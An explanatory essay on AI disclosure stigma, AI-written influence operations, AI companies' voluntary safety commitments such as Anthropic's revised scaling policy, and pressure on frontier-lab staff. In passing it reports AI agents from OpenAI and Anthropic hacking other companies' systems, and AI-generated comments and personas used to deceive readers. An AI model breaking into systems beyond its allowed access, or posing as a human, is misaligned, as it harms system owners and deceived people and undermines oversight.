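The case also gives others a reason to conceal similar deception, because the researchers suffered only after they told the truth. A marketing firm that ran the same accounts would have no ethics committee expecting it to come forward, and if it had seen what happened in Zurich, it would probably stay silent.

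### A novel and a video game

Many readers and players are suspicious of AI in creative work, but their suspicion does not always hurt the maker much. In March 2026, though, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and withdrew the British one. Readers had argued online for months that much of the prose seemed to come from AI, and *The New York Times* had presented the evidence to the company. Ballard denied using AI herself and said that someone she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had done so.

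In the same month, the South Korean studio Pearl Abyss released the video game *Crimson Desert*, and players soon spotted images in it that looked AI-made. The studio apologised, said it had meant to replace the images before release, and admitted it should have disclosed them. The game still sold about three million copies in roughly its first week.

AI mattered more to the novel than to the game. Readers of a novel are paying for the author's prose, whereas a few paintings on a wall are a small part of a very large game. Many players had also bought the game before the news spread. The novel also had a gatekeeper with a reputation of its own, Hachette, which could end the book's release with one decision. The game had no such gatekeeper, so each player would have had to give up a game they wanted. Exposure can even bring an audience. The Velvet Sundown, a "band" on Spotify, passed a million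 monthly listeners in July 2025, as the news spread that its music was AI-made.

*Shy Girl* also shows the danger of relying on suspicion. Ballard lost her publishing deal without any hearing, and if her account is true, someone else used the AI. If readers enforce a norm against AI writing by judging style, they will sometimes punish people who merely write like a chatbot.

### Covert influence operations

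A covert influence operation spreads political messages while hiding who is behind them. AI makes it cheaper to write the comments and invent the personas that post them. Some of the Zurich methods would suit such an operation well, but stigma deters the people who run one much less than it deters the Zurich researchers.

When readers expose an account, it loses its standing, but the operator can replace it in minutes. The staff are usually anonymous, and their employer pays them to deceive, so exposure doesn't necessarily harm their careers. A government that sponsors the work can deny it. The people who disapprove most are often citizens of the target country, who have no dealings with the operators to break off. In the first section's inequality, social loss and guilt are both close to zero.

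Public exposure can do little to deter deception, as the Russian operation Doppelganger shows. It copied the websites of news outlets such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filled the copies with false articles. Researchers at EU DisinfoLab exposed it in September 2022, and in July 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on people and organisations involved. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that people linked to the operation had been using its models to write comments in five languages.

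Disapproval has more effect on the businesses that such operations need, such as social media platforms, advertising agencies and AI companies, because these are publicly known and have customers and staff who may object. OpenAI banned the Doppelganger accounts, whose owners could not have been shamed into stopping. However, an operation can move to a less scrupulous supplier or run a freely available model on its own computers, where no company can ban it.

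### Will the stigma fade?

A common reply is that these problems are temporary, because nobody will think less of a person for using AI once everyone does. Some evidence supports this. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of co-workers, argues that people can infer less about someone from their AI use as the tools become standard. In Reif and colleagues' hiring task, the people who held AI use against others were those who did not use it themselves, and there are fewer non-users each year. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a 2026 study of news readers, found that not every disclosure of AI use lowers trust.

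Other evidence suggests the penalty may last. In Schilke and Reimann's original experiments, even participants who knew AI well and frequently used it trusted people less for disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann later identified three reasons for this loss of trust. One, the impression that using AI is untypical, should weaken as AI use spreads. It is less clear that people will stop caring about the other two, whether a colleague made an effort and whether a condolence letter is sincere. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is still unclear whether the penalty will fade.

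Even if it does, people will not necessarily become more honest. If *S* falls from 10 to 2 and *D* stays at 30, concealment is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below about 6%, so many more people should disclose. But *D* may fall too, because hiding something that everyone does seems less scandalous. If *D* falls to 6, the threshold is back at 25%. Honesty improves only if people become more accepting of AI use but still object to lies about it, much as most readers accept that a politician has a speechwriter but would object to a forged endorsement.

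Employers and publishers can affect whether people disclose AI use more directly than the public can. They can stop penalising declared use, ask about AI use in a standard form, and check some of the answers. The Arizona researchers think the threat of exposure can motivate people to disclose if an organisation enforces its disclosure rule. Like the diamond club's rule, such a rule has a penalty and someone to apply it, even though it is not a law.

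None of this would do much to stop bots from posing as people, because their operators usually benefit from the deception itself. The Zurich researchers said that telling users about the AI would have made their study unfeasible. A company whose chatbot sells more under a human name has a similar reason to hide the AI, even if nobody thinks any worse of chatbots.

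## Do AI companies keep safety promises that no court can enforce?

AI companies have mostly kept safety promises that demand little of them and that outsiders can check, such as publishing a document. Their record is weaker on vague promises and on those that only insiders can check. The most demanding promise is to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. Companies have attached exceptions to this promise, and Anthropic, the first to make it, withdrew its original version in February 2026.

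### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

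Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.)

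A zero means that the researchers found no published proof, so a company may have acted on a promise and still scored zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, because publishing detailed defences may help a thief. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-made images and audio was 92%, but half the companies made no models of that kind and passed by default. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also help to advertise the models.

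The scores are also not evidence that the promises changed anything, since a company gets the same credit for something it would have done anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Some of that gap is probably because the commitments suited some businesses better than others. For example, a company that mostly builds on other companies' models has few model weights to protect.

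### When outsiders find a problem

A better test of a safety promise is how a company responds when someone else finds a fault. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of frontier models since March 2023. Of these findings, 179 met the paper's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that it linked to the finding.

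Companies may have acted on some of that 86% of warnings, since a company can fix a fault quietly or credit its own testers. But customers and journalists can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so they have little basis for praising one company and blaming another. Governments rarely responded. The researchers found some policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings they could trace to a particular model or developer, and only one of those responses was binding.

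Companies also control much of the evidence that could be used against them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The cards cited 519 evaluations, 68% of them internal. Some outside evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. The chance of exposure, *q* in the first section's inequality, therefore depends partly on what the company chooses to test and publish.

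### The promise to stop

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises, such as that if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

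OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have done so. The frameworks later became a model for laws in California, New York and the European Union. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

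These pause commitments had exceptions long before 2026. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, had a broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind and OpenAI included similar exceptions in 2025. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge the change publicly.

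Each exception is reasonable on its own, since one company's pause may achieve little if the others continue. Together, the exceptions put the companies in the same position as the ten firms in the earlier example, where each firm's willingness to comply depended on how many others did. As a result, one developer that never made the promise can release all the others from it.

### Why Anthropic changed it

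Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from more demanding "industry-wide recommendations", which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

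Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Its danger thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The American government had moved slowly on safety. Some of the safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to build, such as security that meets the highest standard from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

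The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model fell just short of a danger threshold, because declaring that the model had crossed it would have forced the company to pay for costly safeguards or stop. Students at the University of Virginia had a similar reason not to convict classmates when the only penalty was expulsion.

In return for the change, Anthropic promised to publish more information. It would release a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some of the models it used only internally. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grade itself on the goals it contained. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

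Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports. But they thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A broken promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas a report admitting that risk is too high would attract much less attention.

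Critics' more basic complaint was that many people had believed the commitment was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. If the exceptions always made it conditional, Anthropic had received credit for a stronger promise than it had made, and if not, it had abandoned the promise when it became inconvenient. Either way, people have reason to trust its next promise less. The collective problem Anthropic describes is real and helps explain the change, but it was foreseeable in 2023, so it is a weaker excuse for having let people believe the commitment was binding.

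Anthropic has also changed its default. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Since a company rarely knows exactly what its rivals are doing, the default will often determine which safeguards it uses.

### Cheaper to rewrite than to break

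A company can escape a voluntary commitment without breaking it, by announcing a new one. Let *G* be what it would gain by not keeping the promise, *q* × *S* the loss it expects if it breaks the promise secretly, and *R* the trust it would lose by changing the promise openly. Leaving guilt aside, the promise holds only when

*G* ≤ *q* × *S* and *G* ≤ *R*

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a company would lose 100 by keeping its promise to pause. If it secretly broke the promise, it would have an 80% chance of being caught and losing 150, an expected loss of 120, so it would rather pause than cheat. But if it would lose only 40 by frankly explaining itself and revising its policy, it will do that instead. Harsher condemnation of secret breaches would make no difference, because the company isn't planning one.

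The states that left the landmine treaty also left openly. *R* will tend to be small when a company has good reasons, as Williams and Freund's change of mind suggests, and even smaller once another company has gone first. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in exchange.

### What the later versions say

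Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The first of these revisions made clear that it might still pause in cases where it had not promised to. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the wording is that it "would strongly consider pausing". Its firm promises to delay a "highly capable" model cover two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
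- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The second condition is hard to meet. If there were four such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know.

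Some of the revisions strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Another revision weakened it by letting the company show unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

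One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and if that trend seems likely to make progress faster still. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

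Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this conclusion on expected models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. At this point the policy requires a pause only if one of the two conditions above applies. It calls for work on security, closer monitoring of internal AI use, and Risk Reports with outside review. Concern for its reputation may not be the only reason Anthropic made the admission, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing faces legal penalties.

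The outside review made Anthropic's conduct somewhat more visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers therefore know that an independent reviewer saw the material, but they can't check METR's judgement themselves.

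Anthropic has kept some of its new promises. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, about six months after the first. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months before its deadline. The company set this goal and judged its own success, but it had at least said in advance that it would compare the system with the combined findings of outsiders it pays to report weaknesses.

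### Grades from a campaign group

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

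The institute also campaigns on AI, and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its representative Anthony Aguirre said "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" in a statement reported in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). The outside panel gives some protection against bias, but the institute chooses what the panel grades, and someone less worried about extinction might give that risk less weight.

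Its ranking is more credible because Wang and colleagues, using a different method, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. But companies score higher under both methods if they publish more, so a careful company that says little would do badly on either.

### When exposure changed conduct

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Within about a week, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not take their shares and had released most of them from the promise.

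The norm then spread to a rival, Anthropic, which acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them. Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to stop people raising safety concerns.

In 2025, companies also published overdue safety documents after public criticism. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a safety report. After criticism, it published a short one in April and a fuller one at the end of the month. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May deadline for finishing a safety framework, then released its Grok 4 model in July without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published both documents in August, but European rules for such models began to apply that month, so embarrassment may not have been the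 only reason.

Each of these demands was for one specific act, and anyone could see whether the company had done it. Complying also required little sacrifice. OpenAI gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, and Google had presumably already run most of the tests it was slow to describe. None of the companies had to delay a model or give a rival an advantage. The companies also cared what the critics thought, because AI companies compete hard for researchers, and few researchers want an employer that can take back their pay.

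In 2023 OpenAI made another promise, to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. It broke up the team responsible in May 2024, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received anything near that share. No comparable reversal followed. Computing power is expensive, OpenAI could have used it for products, and outsiders could not check who received it.

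Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that competition for staff can raise standards more generally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible because recruits lose nothing by explaining a choice they have already made. It should work best for practices that rivals can copy without slowing down.

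### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

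The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that they promised to work to ensure that their AI would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This standard is clearer than most because the owner of a hacked system may notice the breach and has good reason to complain.

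The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they then agreed to do.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists, but probably not its authority |
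| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls | Whether it appears, and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether it met, if the company says so |

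The dates are an improvement because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet, so a company that doesn't hold the meeting can say it tried. Each company also hires its own auditor. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, became stricter when it began to require outside audits, but an auditor who depends on the client for future work has a reason to be lenient.

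It is also unclear who would punish a company that broke the accord. Trump is the obvious candidate. He could embarrass a company with one post, and he told reporters he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety. But he has presented the accord as a success, and accusing a company of breaking it would undermine that claim. There are also financial ties, since Greg Brockman, who attended for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The public might be less forgiving. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

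The public can read the accord, but the administration would not release a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models that it reviewed in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". A company that breaks voluntary rules risks no fine, and if the rules are also secret, it doesn't risk disapproval either, because outsiders can't tell that it broke them.

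### The Paris Call and a limit on capability

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a company that skips a test can say that testing was not appropriate. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which is a firmer commitment but depends on each company to report its own failures. The news site The Next Web reported that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

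Altman and Brockman proposed something more ambitious on 30 November. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This would be a shared pause commitment, which answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. It needs a measure of ability that all the companies accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

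perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Here *N* is the number of words in a test passage, and *p* is the probability the model gave each word before seeing it. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight equally likely words. If it gives every correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

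Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number, which an auditor could calculate with the right access to a model and an agreed text. Anthropic had found its own thresholds ambiguous because it had no measure this simple. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, so this was a dispute about the measure rather than a refusal.

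If he is right, a company could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. Anti-doping authorities face a similar problem with drugs that are not on their banned list, which they update every year. AI companies would probably have to revise their measure as often, and each revision would favour some of them over others.

| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Is a breach clearly defined? | What would follow? |
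|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Only where companies publish evidence | Mostly not | Criticism, or a low score in a study |
| Anthropic's promises to delay | Partly, through Risk Reports and outside reviewers | Not very; they depend on judgements about rivals and "strong" arguments | Lost trust among staff, recruits and customers |
| White House accord | Partly | The dates are clear; the quality of the work is not | Nothing specified, though the accord mentions future laws |
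| Paris Call | Rarely | No, for testing; somewhat, for alerts | Nothing specified |
| Proposed capability limits | Possibly, if auditors get access | Yes, if companies agree on a measure, but it may be the wrong one | Not yet settled |

The last column is the weakest, and better measurement would not fix it. Anthropic suggests in version 3.4 that standards bodies and auditors could review companies' safety arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary means until governments take over. The nuclear operators' institute shows that such a body can work, but its ratings affected members' insurance premiums, and a regulator that backed it could close a plant. An AI standards body would need to control something its members can't easily do without, such as insurance or access to large customers. Otherwise a company that disliked its verdict could leave, just as it can already rewrite its own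 policy.

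## Would stigmatising AI developers and their staff reduce risk?

Stigmatising AI developers could reduce risk if it made their work slower or more careful, but it could also drive away the most cautious employees and leave less cautious ones in charge. Several people resigned from frontier AI companies in 2026 and publicly condemned them, but there is no good evidence yet that this made any company slow down or take fewer risks.

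### Miller's proposal

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash against AI. He argued that the backlash could do more than regulation to delay AI that matches human abilities. He expected people to turn against the industry after losing their jobs, or after seeing others use AI for violence or for sexual purposes that disgusted them.

The backlash would then push talented researchers into fields such as cybersecurity, where they could earn a good living without shame. Miller considers researchers especially vulnerable because they are used to admiration and have little practice coping with contempt. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, and banks, law firms and cloud-computing companies would drop AI developers as clients to protect their own reputations. Politicians would find it easier to ban work that most voters already thought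 was wrong.

By 2025 he was urging people to create this stigma. He argued that nobody will believe someone who warns that AI companies are endangering every child on Earth but stays on friendly terms with the people responsible. He would forgive employees who quit and spoke out. He also thought that most people already distrust the industry without knowing they are in the majority. In a survey that one of his critics cited, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. Publicising such figures might strengthen the stigma, much as learning what other men thought changed some Saudi husbands' behaviour.

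Miller's precedents include chemical weapons, human cloning and landmines. The landmine campaign shows that suppliers can respond to shame. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped to make anti-personnel mines, and 17 of them agreed to stop. But mine components were a tiny part of the business for a company like Motorola, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do little except develop AI. An early reply to Miller similarly argued that AI promises enormous profits, that much of the economy uses the same computers, and that it is hard to define what counts as "doing AI".

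He also cites fields of research that he thinks stigma has crippled, such as behaviour genetics and the study of intelligence. But he says the researchers who stayed in those fields tend to be unusually thick-skinned and disagreeable. If stigma had the same effect in AI, the people developing it would be those who care least what others think of them.

Worried investors may not be easy to shame either. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has said that critics wrongly assume AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. But he accepted that they have a fair point if they are judging a policy that many investors might follow, and not just his choice.

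### Acts, companies and employees

Critics can direct their disapproval at a particular act, at a company or at everyone who works there.

| Target | Example | How to escape disapproval | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act | Condemning the release of a model without a safety report | Publish the report | Few people beyond those who made the decision |
| A company | Cancelling subscriptions to its chatbot | Change the policy, if critics notice and think the change is enough | Employees who opposed the policy |
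| Everyone who works there | Refusing to befriend or hire its staff | Resign | Safety researchers and others who may be reducing the risk |

The successes in the previous section, such as the publication of Google's overdue safety report, all involved pressure over specific acts. Stigma against all employees gives them a reason to leave but no reason to behave better while they stay. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an engineer loses 50 points of social standing for working at a frontier company. If she objected to a rushed release, she would lose another 20 at work and regain none of the 50, so the stigma gives her no reason to object. If critics condemned only the people who approved the release, she could object and lose 20 instead of 50.

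Some people who worry about AI think working at a frontier company should lower a person's standing, whatever their job. One participant in the 2025 debate with Miller said most employees of the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but declined to call them evil because many might behave well in other circumstances. Another thought it was fair to condemn the work, but that condemning the person would end any chance of changing their mind. Miller replied that a decade of respectful conversation had not worked.

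Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, told them that he had chosen his job because he took the risk seriously. After the discussion turned to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, he said that such comparisons did not make him want to deal with the people making them. This is one man's reaction, but disapproval had little effect on the Shasta rancher Frank Ellis for much the same reason.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, holds a middle position. He wants people responsible for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to suffer serious social consequences. But he distinguishes being responsible for that work from being associated with it, and would spare people who develop self-driving cars or are trying to stop superintelligence. Miller largely agreed, but this doesn't settle the hardest case, a safety researcher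 at a frontier company, whose work may make a model less dangerous and also help the company sell it.

A critic can also judge a company by its own stated ideals, as Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He writes that AI companies' leaders admit a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but say that they can't stop the race and can at least run it more safely than their rivals. Soares isn't sure whether that makes it right to take part, but he is sure that anyone who does has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that force the race. He thinks Anthropic is failing in that duty.

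Companies find this kind of criticism hard to dismiss because they chose the standard themselves. But it works only against companies that have professed ideals, so a rival that never claimed to be careful escapes it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, tries to avoid that unfairness in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he argues that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. Condemning Anthropic alone could push people towards less careful companies. One former critic came to regret singling it out, and now advises people who insist on making AI more capable to do so at Anthropic rather than at OpenAI.

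### Who would leave?

Stigma will not affect all employees equally. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them unusually cautious, and stigma leads half of the cautious ones to leave but only 5% of the others.

| | Researchers | Cautious researchers | Cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stigma | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| After, if the company replaces nobody | 815 | 150 | 18% |
| After, if it hires replacements who are not cautious | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

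If the company can't replace the people who left, it has almost a fifth fewer researchers and will probably slow down, although the remaining staff are less cautious. If it can replace them, it becomes less cautious without slowing down. Stigma therefore reduces risk most clearly when it deters people who would be hard to replace and who were mainly making the company's models more capable.

Losing cautious employees matters less if they had little influence. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Such employees may not be restraining the company much.

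High pay makes it easier to ignore disapproval. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A Swedish study by Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu found that workers in more environmentally sustainable industries earned about 9% less than similar workers elsewhere, which suggests that employers can offset moderate disapproval with a fairly small pay premium. Employers would presumably have to pay far more to offset the contempt Miller describes, in which friends and relatives cut off AI researchers.

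Colleagues can also give AI staff the respect that outsiders withhold. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report on how Dario Amodei leads staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests".

Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh reports having had hundreds of conversations with outsiders since then and being surprised by how much they strengthened existing doubts. Zarkesh considers Anthropic's staff sincere and altruistic, but thinks this is part of the problem, because staff who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good can use that belief to justify compromising on safety to keep it ahead, and to answer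 outside critics. However, Zarkesh had already decided to leave, so other employees might hear the same arguments and stay.

The available retention figures predate the 2026 resignations. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. A reputation for caution may have helped Anthropic recruit, although its rapid growth and rising share price would also have attracted people. If reputation was the reason, disapproval mostly moved engineers from one frontier company to another.

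### The resignations of 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said he was leaving the industry. He thought their safety work could not withstand the pressure to keep up with competitors, though he did not call it fake.

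Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that it was new for important employees to endorse the warning and stay. Anthropic's staff evidently discuss this danger openly, so they may not feel ashamed when an outsider accuses them of risking everyone's lives.

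Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided, partly by luck, an incident as serious as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Benton was about to join METR, the independent evaluator.

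David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow larger as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

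These departures probably had different effects on risk. Anthropic lost some ability to build more powerful models when Coxon left. OpenAI lost someone who told the public about its models' dangers. Benton's move may reduce risk even if Anthropic replaced him immediately, because METR gained someone who knows how a frontier company works. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of whether a stigma is making AI safer.

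### Bengio's letter

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an open letter to staff at frontier AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He now rejects the argument that each company must win the race because only it can be trusted to use the technology well.

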